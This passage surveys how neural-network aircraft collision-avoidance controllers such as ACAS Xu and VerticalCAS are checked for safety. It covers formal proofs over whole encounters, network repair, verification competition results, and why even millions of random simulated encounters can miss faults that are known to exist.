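These proofs cover the neighbourhoods of five input points for one of the 45 networks. They show only that the advisory stays the same within each neighbourhood, not that it is correct. A network that always advised a left turn would pass every such test. A failed test doesn't always indicate a fault either, because the advisory has to change somewhere, and a point close to a proper boundary between advisories will fail if δ is large enough. Katz and colleagues therefore expected that engineers would have to set an acceptable δ for each point individually.

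*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) reports a larger test, with 20 points on each of the 45 networks and δ at 0.1. A newer solver, Marabou, settled 893 of the 900 queries within 20 hours each. But the test used points where the winning advisory scored much better than the second-best one, so it avoided the boundaries between advisories, where small changes matter most.

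Global robustness covers all inputs at once. To prove it, the solver compares two copies of the network on slightly different inputs and checks that their scores stay close. This is harder than proving robustness around a single input because it doubles the number of ReLUs and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

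### Why none of the properties rules out a collision

Katz and colleagues sort their ten properties into three categories: the system gives no unnecessary turn advisories, regions that call for one advisory contain no inconsistent ones, and strong turns don't appear when loss of vertical separation is far off. None of the properties refers to a collision, and each concerns a single output at a single moment. They also don't cover most situations. For example, none constrains the advisory when an intruder is 10,000 feet ahead at the same altitude and the previous advisory was clear of conflict.

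A hypothetical network could therefore satisfy all ten properties and still steer into another aircraft. Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude fly in opposite directions on parallel tracks 1,000 feet apart. The ownship flies at 980 feet per second and the intruder, on its right, at 960. If neither turns, they pass at twice the distance that counts as a near mid-air collision. But if the network advises a strong right turn when they are about 12,000 feet apart, and keeps advising it, the ownship moves 1,000 feet to the right in a little over six seconds and hits the intruder.

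No property forbids this. Property 6 applies to the first network used, but only when the intruder is at least 40 degrees off the nose, and here it is about 5 degrees off. Once the turn has begun, a different network runs, and only the first four properties apply to it. Properties 1 and 2 concern distant intruders. Property 3 requires a turn when the intruder is close ahead, but a turn towards the intruder satisfies the property.

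Katz and colleagues did not verify that following the networks' advisories avoids collisions, and left that to future work. Bak and Tran later analyzed the networks in closed loop and found collisions.

### Safe regions for a vertical system

One way to get closer to that goal is to identify the advisories that still allow the aircraft to avoid a collision and require the network to choose one of them. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) tried this on VerticalCAS, a simplified system that gives climb and descend advisories and has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. A near mid-air collision here means two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

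They start from the path that the ownship takes if it follows one advisory exactly. Suppose it is flying level and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The ownship accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, reaches that rate after about three seconds, and then climbs steadily. After t seconds it has gained

25t − 39 feet, for t above about 3

The advisory is safe if a level intruder at the original altitude arrives after ten seconds, when it will be 211 feet below, but unsafe if it arrives after five seconds, when it will be only 86 feet below.

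This test is too strict, because the system can change its advisory during the encounter. Julian and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, "safeable". An advisory is safeable if, after the ownship has followed it for one second, the strongest available climb or descent can still prevent a collision. If the encounter starts in a safeable state and the system always gives a safeable advisory when one exists, the ownship will avoid a collision. A property of single advisories therefore supports a conclusion about the whole encounter, but only in a model that leaves out pilot delay.

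Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, but the boundaries of these regions are curved. Julian and colleagues replaced each curve with straight segments, always enlarging the unsafe side, and cut the regions into slices. The ownship's climb rate also affects the boundaries, so they divided it into 100 ranges and used the worst case in each. This gave 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours to run on nine parallel threads. The queries produced 3,957 counterexamples, about two thirds of them for the clear-of-conflict advisory.

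Some of these counterexamples expose real faults, such as advising "clear of conflict" when a collision is imminent. Many others lie on the boundary between advising a climb and advising a descent. In some encounters, climbing is safeable only on one side of a single point and descending only on the other, so the network would have to switch advisories at exactly that point. Because it only approximates the policy, its switch is always slightly off. Julian and colleagues concluded that the property was too strict for any neural network to satisfy in all situations.

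As with property 2, they found fault with the specification after seeing the results. This time, though, they gave a geometric reason and proposed a replacement, "safeable2", which covers only states where at least two advisories are safeable, so that the network has some room to switch. The new property therefore doesn't cover states with only one safeable advisory, where a mistake can't be corrected later.

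### Repairing the networks

Researchers have also tried to repair networks that fail a property. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) uses gradients to find the units most responsible for a violation and modifies them. *SpecRepair* uses counterexamples to guide the changes. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several methods on ACAS Xu violations, and four, including its own PatchPro, reached a 100% success rate with provable repairs.

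A repair succeeds if the network then satisfies the chosen property, so its value depends on whether that property was right. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) chose property 2 because more networks violate it than any other property, and aimed to repair all 34 violating networks it counted. The repairs were meant to remove behaviour that Katz and colleagues had reported as acceptable six years earlier.

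Repair should also leave the rest of the network's behaviour unchanged. That study didn't have the original training data, so it used the unrepaired network's scores at random inputs as the reference. A repaired network can closely match those scores and still reproduce the original's errors. Boniol and colleagues found that the networks they tested often disagreed with their lookup tables where the tables called for a turn.

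*Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) took its target from the lookup table instead. It made very small changes to only the last layer of a network until two sets of wrong outputs became the weak left turn that the table prescribes. But even a small change to the last layer can alter the scores for inputs far from the repaired points, so anything proved about the old network has to be checked again on the new one.

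## Checking whole encounters for collisions

Researchers were proving statements about whole encounters before Reluplex appeared. Their proofs were about the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, which uses a lookup table and advises climbs and descents.

### Safe regions for the table-based system

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first published this work in 2015 and extended it in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016). The collision-avoidance office of the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored it. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to analyze directly together with the aircraft's continuous motion. So the group first used a theorem prover to establish safe regions for the climb and descent advisories, which are sets of positions and velocities from which following the advisory prevents every near mid-air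 collision. A program then compared the table's advisories with those regions.

The proofs use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. Its central statements have the form

p → [α] q

This means that if condition p holds at the start, then q holds after every possible run of the program α. Here p requires the intruder to be in the safe region of the current advisory, and q requires the aircraft to be more than 500 feet apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically. The program α repeats three steps:

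1. The system keeps its current advisory or switches to another one whose safe region contains the intruder.
2. The pilot chooses a vertical acceleration.
3. Both aircraft move according to their equations of motion. The ownship must either have reached the advised rate of climb or descent already or accelerate towards it at no less than a set minimum.

A run can stop at any moment and include any number of repetitions, so the theorem covers the whole encounter, however long it lasts. The proof relies on a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every repetition preserves.

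The theorem assumes that both aircraft hold their horizontal course and speed and that the intruder also holds its climb rate. One version assumes that the pilot responds immediately, and another allows a delay, typically five seconds for a first advisory. The delay makes a large difference when, for example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and the ownship is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds immediately, the ownship is 100 feet above the intruder after about 5.6 seconds. In the version with a delay, the pilot may do anything in the first five seconds, including dive with an acceleration of half of gravity. The ownship could then lose about 200 feet and be falling at 80 feet per second when the pilot starts to comply. If the pilot then pulled up at the minimum rate, a quarter of gravity, the ownship would not be 100 feet above its original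 altitude until about 45 seconds after the advisory. The theorem guarantees safety only if the intruder arrives later than that.

The engineers designing ACAS X objected that the regions in the group's first results were too strict. The system often starts with a mild advisory or none and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep getting closer, so an advisory that would be unsafe if it never changed can be acceptable early in an encounter. The group then introduced the safeable condition, which Julian and colleagues later used for VerticalCAS. For an advisory to climb, either the strongest further climb must prevent a collision from the lowest path the ownship could have taken, or the strongest reversal must prevent a collision from the highest path. This version of the theorem again assumes an immediate response.

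The comparison covered all 648 billion states for which the table stores scores, and took about eight days on ten computers with 48 cores each. In some of those states, the table's advisory conflicted with the theorem. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between stored states, and they proved nothing about the values in between. The comparison also assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds. A conflict does not always mean a collision, because the group proved that their conditions are sufficient for safety but not that they are necessary.

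### Rounding the state and searching backwards

Bak and Tran set out to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks avoid collisions under ideal assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The task is still large because the intruder can approach from any direction at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second, and an encounter can involve more than a hundred advisories.

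Changing the controller made the task manageable. Just before a network runs, an extra step rounds the relative position, the heading and the two speeds to a grid. Only the network's input is rounded, and the aircraft still move as before. The network then gives the same advisory for every state in a grid cell, so running it once is enough to check the whole cell. This needs no solver and works for a network of any size or type. But the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of inputs, so the method only works for controllers with few inputs.

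Bak and Tran search backwards from collisions. Only the relative geometry matters, so they place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They divide all the collision states around it into small sets and search backwards from each one.

1. It assumes a last advisory, for example a strong left turn.
2. It computes where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed advisory the equations of motion are linear, so multiplying by a matrix gives the exact set of earlier states.
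3. It finds the cells in that earlier set where a network would have advised a strong left turn. The advisory before that one determines which network was running, so the search tries all five possibilities. It discards every cell that gives a different advisory, because that history could not have happened.
4. It repeats the process from the remaining cells. If no cells remain on any branch, no encounter can end in this set. If the search reaches a cell where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision.

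Starting the search from collisions saves much work, because the circle that counts as a near mid-air collision covers less than a ten-thousandth of the area in which the system operates. The search runs once for aircraft at the same altitude and once for aircraft that are losing vertical separation, where τ falls by one each second.

Bak and Tran proved that if the search finds no path from any of the sets, the rounded system is safe. Any path to a collision must end in one of the sets. Each earlier state on that path lies in a cell that gives the required advisory, so the search would have kept the cell and followed the path back to its start.

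When the search finds a collision in the rounded system, the program runs the original system from the same starting state. If the original avoids the collision, the program halves one of the grid sizes and searches again. They also proved a form of completeness, that this process ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one. If a whole neighbourhood of starting states leads to a collision through the same advisories, a fine enough grid will isolate part of it, and any starting state chosen there leads to a collision in the original. If only isolated starting states lead to a collision, the process still ends in theory, because computer numbers have limited precision, but it might need an impractical number of refinements.

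### Collisions in the original networks

For the full operating range, Bak and Tran used cells 500 feet wide, speed steps of 100 feet per second and heading steps of 1.5 degrees. Four position squares, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, 5 advisories and the 2 altitude cases give 1,267,200 sets of collision states. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, so it didn't need to finish, and the original networks also led to a collision from the same starting state.

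In one of these encounters, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship from beyond the system's range. The network issues a turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range, which would probably mean retraining the networks. They also suggest adding a "do not turn" advisory, since the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the pilot free to turn into danger.

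They were particularly concerned by another encounter, a tail chase. The ownship is already moving away from the intruder's straight path when the system orders a turn that brings it back into that path. Without the system, there would have been no collision. The usual measure compares the number of near mid-air collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters, so a system can do well on it and still cause some collisions.

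In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the intruder flies at only 390.1 feet per second. A few seconds before the collision, the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the ownship, and the number representing its bearing jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the aircraft have barely moved relative to each other. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause. They also tried random simulation, which found collisions only at less extreme speeds.

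Under the ideal assumptions, only the controller and the limits of its design can cause these collisions. But Bak and Tran ran the encounters with the networks, not the lookup table, so their results don't show whether compressing the table caused the collisions or the table would have led to them too.

### What the limited proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They also refined the grid to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. This time they checked 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. Under the ideal assumptions, this proves the rounded system safe at these ownship speeds, for every intruder speed up to 1,200 feet per second and every direction of approach.

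The proof doesn't cover the original networks, which receive exact inputs and may give a different advisory from the rounded system within a single cell. When Bak and Tran lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was no longer safe. After further refinement, they found a collision with the original networks in which the ownship flew at 964.1 feet per second, only about 36 feet per second below the range the proof covers. Vertical separation was due to run out 75 seconds after the start of that encounter.

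That range is also narrow. The networks are meant to work at ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof covers less than a fifth of that span. The proof's lower limit of 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than airliners normally cruise.

The search checks for collisions only once a second, so the proof also doesn't strictly rule out a near mid-air collision that begins and ends between two checks. Two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in that time. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets.

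Engineers could remove the mismatch between the two systems by building the rounding step into the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft uses the same controller that was verified. Bak and Tran suggest this as an attractive route to certification, although it would usually make performance slightly worse. The controller would behave like a large lookup table but need only as much memory as the networks.

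### Following sets of states forwards

Most closed-loop tools work in the other direction, using forward reachability. They start with a set of possible initial states, compute every advisory the network could give for a state in the set, and move the set forward under each advisory. They usually enlarge the sets at each step to simplify the calculation. As with approximate star sets, the result can prove safety, but an overlap with the collision states is inconclusive.

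Bak and Tran compare their method with an earlier forward analysis of HorizontalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS Xu with fewer networks, half as many units per layer, and a range of 50,000 feet. The earlier analysis fixed the ownship's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185, but still took 227 hours of processor time, mostly to analyze the networks over 74 million small regions. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 seconds, or about two hours of processor time if the run kept all 128 of their server's processors busy.

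Bak and Tran's faster method proves a result about a modified controller under ideal conditions. The forward analysis encloses every possible output of the unmodified networks, and it can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay. But Bak and Tran's method is much better at finding collisions, because a path through the forward analysis's enlarged sets often corresponds to no real encounter.

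### Proofs without a time limit

Forward analysis usually covers a fixed period, often only seconds. This is a serious limitation for a system such as adaptive cruise control, which must stay safe for the whole journey. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a way to transfer a proof that covers unlimited time from a set of rules to a neural network.

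In a simplified version of their cruise-control example, a car is closing on the one ahead at 20 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes a decision once a second. Braking to match the other car's speed uses up 40 metres of the gap. Waiting another second before braking uses up 20 metres more, so the car may wait only if the gap is more than 60 metres. A proof in differential dynamic logic can show that a car obeying such rules never hits the one ahead, provided the car ahead keeps a constant speed.

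The network then has to satisfy only an open-loop property. In every state where the car can still avoid a collision, the network must choose an action that the rules allow. For example, if the gap is between 40 and 60 metres at that closing speed, it must brake hard enough. If the property holds, the proof for the rules also applies to the network. That proof already covers the physics, so a solver needs to examine only the network.

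Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the boundaries are curved, as they are for the VerticalCAS safe regions. Teuber and colleagues also approximate the curves with straight pieces so that an existing verifier can handle them. When the verifier reports a counterexample, their tool finds the surrounding region in which the network is linear and checks that region against the exact curve, which removes the false alarms caused by the approximation.

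For aircraft, the rules were taken from the first theorem of Jeannin and colleagues and applied to the networks of a vertical collision-avoidance system, each with 270 ReLUs. The tests assumed an intruder in level flight, with 6 to 40 seconds until a possible collision. Of the eight networks tested, only the two that run after the advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" satisfied the rules. The other six each had between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the previous advisory was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and the network reversed it to a descent of at least the same rate. A near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

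The two proofs leave out clear-of-conflict advisories, so a network could pass even if it fails to warn the pilot when it should. They also assume that the pilot responds immediately. When Teuber and colleagues checked climbing or descending intruders, they found counterexamples for these two networks too. The rules used to check the networks come from the strict theorem that the ACAS X engineers had objected to, so the system might still correct some of the flagged advisories in time.

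### Intruders that manoeuvre

Jeannin and colleagues, like Bak and Tran, assumed that the intruder keeps a constant velocity. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) call this assumption rigid and extend the ACAS X models to intruders that manoeuvre. They treat an encounter as a game between the two aircraft, so safety no longer depends on the intruder flying predictably.

A learned controller can do badly against such an opponent. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network in a simplified two-dimensional game in which the intruder steers to intercept the ownship, which can accelerate a third harder. They divided the possible situations into 23.2 million cells and identified 185,000 as critical, meaning that the ownship can still escape but only if it acts correctly at once. They proved the network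 safe in 21,400 of these, about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios entered a critical cell, so a controller that can fail in most critical cells could still look good on average.

### Bounding the probability of a collision

If a proof allows every possible manoeuvre, it may fail because of a sequence of accelerations that would almost never occur. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, therefore gave each acceleration a probability and calculated an upper limit on the chance of a collision. (The first author is Sydney Katz, whereas Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.)

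The method was tested on a version of VerticalCAS. In the model, the intruder is equally likely each second to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The ownship responds one second late. After an advisory to climb, it accelerates upwards with 80% probability and, to represent pilot error, downwards with 20% probability.

The calculation divides the possible states into cells and uses ReluVal to find every advisory that the network could give in each cell. Cells that overlap the collision zone have a probability of one. The limit for any other cell c follows from

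P(c) = max Σ pᵢ · max P(c′)

The outer maximum is over the advisories possible in the cell, and pᵢ is the probability of each random outcome. The inner maximum is over the cells c′ that the outcome could lead to. Because the method always takes the worst advisory and the worst next cell, the true probability in the model is at most P(c).

These worst cases accumulate, so the first calculation, on a simplified problem with a fixed intruder descent rate, gave an upper limit of 1, which every probability satisfies. Splitting cells where the possible next cells had very different probabilities reduced the limit to 0.0305, and splitting cells where the choice of advisory mattered most reduced it to 0.0268. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The result was that, with 40 seconds to go, the probability of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605 from any starting state,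 and below 0.0473 when both aircraft are flying level. Early in the project, the method also exposed an error in the bounds used to generate the networks' policy, which Katz and colleagues say would otherwise have been easy to miss.

A limit of 0.0605 is about one in 17, far above the rate of roughly one in 7,000 that Julian and colleagues measured for the ACAS Xu networks in simulation. The two figures are for different systems. The simulated rate is also an average over many encounters, most of them easy, while the limit applies to the worst possible start and includes the error that the method adds for safety.

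The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the model. The model treats each second's acceleration as an independent random draw, so the chance that a pilot moves the wrong way for five seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. But a real error can have a lasting cause, such as the air traffic controller's instruction at Überlingen.

### The present scale of closed-loop proofs

The annual ARCH-COMP competition shows what current tools can do. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmark problems, which include controlling cars, pendulums, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. No controller has more than a thousand units or five hidden layers. The tools proved, disproved and left unsettled almost exactly the same cases as in 2025, although one tool became much faster on several problems.

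The benchmark based on VerticalCAS is small. The intruder starts between 129 and 133 feet below the ownship, with 25 seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The ownship has one of four exact vertical speeds, and the property requires the aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten one-second steps. In the full problem, the pilot can often choose among three accelerations at each step. The tools simplify this by always taking either the middle one or the one that brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach, the two tools that tried both rules, agreed on every case:

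| Pilot's acceleration | −19.5 ft/s | −22.5 ft/s | −25.5 ft/s | −28.5 ft/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | Proved | Proved | Violated | Violated |
| Worst | Proved | Violated | Violated | Violated |

For an initial speed of −22.5 feet per second, the result depends entirely on how the pilot follows the advisory. None of these results shows whether the aircraft would collide, because the ten steps end 15 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

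Longer or more complex problems are still hard to verify. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and a controller with three hidden layers of 64 units. It must climb to a target height and be holding it after five seconds. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when its developers shrank the range of each uncertain starting value to a hundredth of its original size.

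No tool has solved the full docking problem, in which the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller works, but the sets CORA computes grow too large over the 40 seconds to prove it. JuliaReach proved it for half the range of starting speeds.

Training can make a controller easier to verify. The competition includes two neural network controllers of the same size for a robot that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. One is an ordinary controller, and the other was trained on sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the other.

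Small changes to the model can also reverse a result. In the single-pendulum problem, three tools proved that the controller brings the pendulum into the required range of angles in time, assuming the controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumes the controller updates continuously. Under that assumption, its developers found a starting state from which the same controller fails.

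## What millions of simulated encounters can show

Closed-loop proofs cover every encounter in a simplified model of flight. Engineers normally judge collision avoidance by running a large random sample of encounters in a more realistic model and counting how often the aircraft come too close.

### Where the encounters come from

The sample comes from an encounter model, a probability distribution over how aircraft meet. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built US models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the country. They picked out the close encounters and fitted two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network is a graph of which quantities depend on which, so the model can reproduce patterns such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. One network samples the starting situation, and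 the other samples how the aircraft's motion changes from one time step to the next.

When air traffic control guides the aircraft, its instructions often link their paths, so the model generates both paths together. For aircraft that fly by sight without such guidance, it generates the paths separately and then combines them. When there is too little data on a new type of aircraft, modellers rely on expert judgement. A model made for one purpose can be wrong for another. *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019) points out that encounters designed to trigger avoidance manoeuvres may not suit a system meant to keep aircraft well apart.

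### The risk ratio

The standard measure of safety compares the same encounters with and without the system:

risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it)

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes nine tenths of the risk. Simulations count near mid-air collisions instead of actual collisions because the simulator can then treat each aircraft as a point. Fewer than one in ten of these near collisions would be an actual collision, according to the 2025 review by Katz and colleagues.

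MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) ran the current version of TCAS through 500,000 encounters and found a risk ratio of 1.59%, a 63-fold reduction in risk, when both aircraft carry the system and follow its advisories. The reduction is about eightfold if only one aircraft has TCAS.

Results depend heavily on which encounters are simulated. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues report results for ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). On about 6 million encounters from the US radar model, it had 1.74 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, against 2.18 for TCAS, a reduction of 20%. On a much more dangerous set of 100,000 encounters, the figures were 187 and 411, a reduction of 54%. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, added ACAS X to its standards in 2022, and its *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022)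 cites a simulated reduction of about 20%.

Some standards set thresholds for such measures that a system must meet. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) does this for smaller unmanned aircraft that encounter crewed ones in lower-risk airspace. Its thresholds may change, since the first task listed in ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* is "Refining the Risk Ratios". NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concludes that each combination of sensor, aircraft and airspace needs its own assessment, so a pass for one installation does not cover another.

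### Collisions that the system causes

A threshold on the risk ratio limits only the total number of collisions, whatever their cause. Suppose that without the system, 1,000 out of a million encounters end in a near mid-air collision. With it, 100 of those still do, and so do 20 encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The risk ratio is 0.12, a large improvement overall, even though the system made those 20 encounters more dangerous.

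*Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023) reports the two parts of the risk ratio separately. In this example, the unresolved risk ratio is 0.10 and the induced risk ratio, which covers collisions caused by the avoidance manoeuvres, is 0.02. According to the paper, some induced collisions are normal because encounters change as they unfold, but a large number could mean the logic is creating a hazard under specific conditions.

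The tail chase that Bak and Tran found is a collision induced by the ACAS Xu networks. The intruder flew at 1,100 feet per second and the ownship at 114. If both had flown straight, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart. But the network commanded a right turn when the intruder was still about 54,500 feet behind. After 54 seconds of right turns, the aircraft were 254 feet apart.

### Random tests of a system known to be unsafe

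Bak and Tran had already shown by backward search that the networks can cause collisions, so they could test whether random simulation would have revealed the problem. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with both aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches with changing vertical separation. Each encounter started just outside the system's range, with directions and speeds drawn uniformly from the full operating range. As in their proof, the sensors were perfect and the intruder flew straight.

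| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Fastest ownship in a simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Ownship speed in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

Most of the simulated collisions at the same altitude involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. One sentence in the paper reverses this, but its figures are clear. The slowest intruder in any of these collisions flew at 927.6 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.1. Even 150 million random runs therefore gave a misleading picture of which speeds were dangerous.

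A system with proven faults can still achieve an excellent risk ratio, and by a rough estimate these networks would have. From about 62,000 feet away, a danger zone 1,000 feet wide fills roughly 1/390 of a full circle. Since the directions were random, about one run in 390 would have ended in a near mid-air collision without the system, or some 3,850 per batch. With the networks there were 17, which gives a risk ratio of roughly half a percent. This estimate is based on geometry and artificial encounters, and is not comparable with the TCAS figure.

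When vertical separation is changing, a collision requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally at the moment they lose vertical separation. Random starting states rarely produce that timing, with or without the system, so the much lower count for these encounters doesn't show that the networks handle them better.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester had run only one batch with changing vertical separation. When the expected number of collisions is 0.07, the probability of seeing none is e⁻⁰·⁰⁷, or about 93%. The tester would probably have reported no collisions in 1.5 million encounters, even though the system can cause them.

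A clean test does put a limit on the failure rate. If each run fails with probability p, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If each simulated encounter is independent and has probability p of ending in failure, the chance of seeing no failures in n encounters falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n encounters without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. The rule applies to any repeated independent test, including tests of AI agents.

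A tester who sees no collisions in 1.5 million runs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 500,000. That would be correct for the system Bak and Tran tested, which had a measured rate of about one in 21 million, but the result wouldn't distinguish it from a system that never fails. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision, the tester would need about 64 million runs, or 43 batches of 1.5 million. That estimate is uncertain because the measured rate is based on only seven collisions. Its 95% range is about 31 million to 160 million runs.

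The limit also holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If a dangerous situation makes up one encounter in a billion in the sampled distribution but one in a thousand on a particular route, a test with no failures is weak evidence that the route is safe. Bak and Tran's uniform sampling has a similar limitation, since speeds and directions in real traffic aren't uniformly distributed. Their counts show how easily random testing can miss a known fault, but they don't predict how often the networks would cause a collision in service.

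The original evaluation by Julian and colleagues used 1.5 million varied encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.546 × 10⁻⁴ with the lookup table and 1.272 × 10⁻⁴ with a single large network, or about 232 and 191 near mid-air collisions if every encounter counted equally. Bak and Tran note that such results, unlike those of a test under ideal assumptions, don't show whether the uncertainty or the system itself was at fault.

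Chance also affects comparisons between systems. In the later evaluation of 10 million encounters, the final 45 networks had about 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, if every encounter counted equally. Two random samples of this size would typically differ by about 54 through chance alone. Running both systems on the same encounters can reduce that noise, but from the totals alone we can conclude only that the networks did about as well as the table. The first set of networks had done worse than the table by far more than chance would explain.

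Tuning a system on one set of encounters also tends to make its score on that set too favourable. The 3/n rule then no longer applies, so the final test needs new encounters. The ACAS X team, for example, spent 15 months alternating between simulation and adjustments to the logic.

### Searching for failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Each failure counts with the weight

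w = p(x) / q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of encounter x in the encounter model and q(x) is its probability in the altered sample.

Suppose one type of encounter makes up 0.1% of the encounters in the model and the tester raises its share to 50%. Each failure of that type then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If a million runs produce 100 such failures, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000,000, or one in 5 million. Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million runs to produce one failure on average.

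It is hard to know which encounters to favour. If the altered sample underrepresents a dangerous type, the estimate will probably be too low, and the error may not be visible in the results. The cross-entropy method chooses the sampling distribution over several rounds, using the results of each round to set the distribution for the next.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely path to a failure instead of estimating how often failures happen. Lee and colleagues treat the simulation as a game in which a search algorithm chooses the disturbances at each step. Here, the disturbances are how the pilots fly when they are not following an advisory. The algorithm gets a reward for causing a near mid-air collision or, if the aircraft miss each other, a penalty equal to their closest distance. It also scores higher for choosing likely actions, which steers it away from collisions that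 require very improbable flying.

The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. It doesn't need access to the collision-avoidance system's internal workings, so Lee and colleagues could test the compiled software that the US Federal Aviation Administration gave them.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with a prototype of ACAS Xa and found near mid-air collisions in 18. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The 18% is the search's success rate, not a collision rate, and they judged the failures they analysed to be extremely rare in practice. When the search found nothing, they couldn't tell whether the encounter was safe or the algorithm had missed a collision.

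Searches with three aircraft found collisions in 25 of 100 encounters and exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which should climb and which should descend. If one aircraft receives conflicting messages, it stays level while the others go around it. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, so the system told them all to follow the same climb rate and they gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem and were working on it. The proofs for ACAS Xu could not have revealed such a fault, because they cover only one intruder.

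Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. They kept 27,000 paths from 2,700 starting situations, and only ACAS X failed on 28 of those paths. In several of these failures, ACAS X gave its advisory later than TCAS. Waiting longer helps ACAS X avoid unnecessary alerts, but leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. The reverse search found 39 paths on which only TCAS failed.

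### What simulation can include

These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but unlike Bak and Tran's proof, they included manoeuvring aircraft and a pilot delay of five seconds for a first advisory and three for later ones. Some of the collisions would not have happened without the delay. In one encounter, the system issued a climb advisory to a pilot whose aircraft was above the other one. By the time the pilot responded, the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, and the climb brought them back together.

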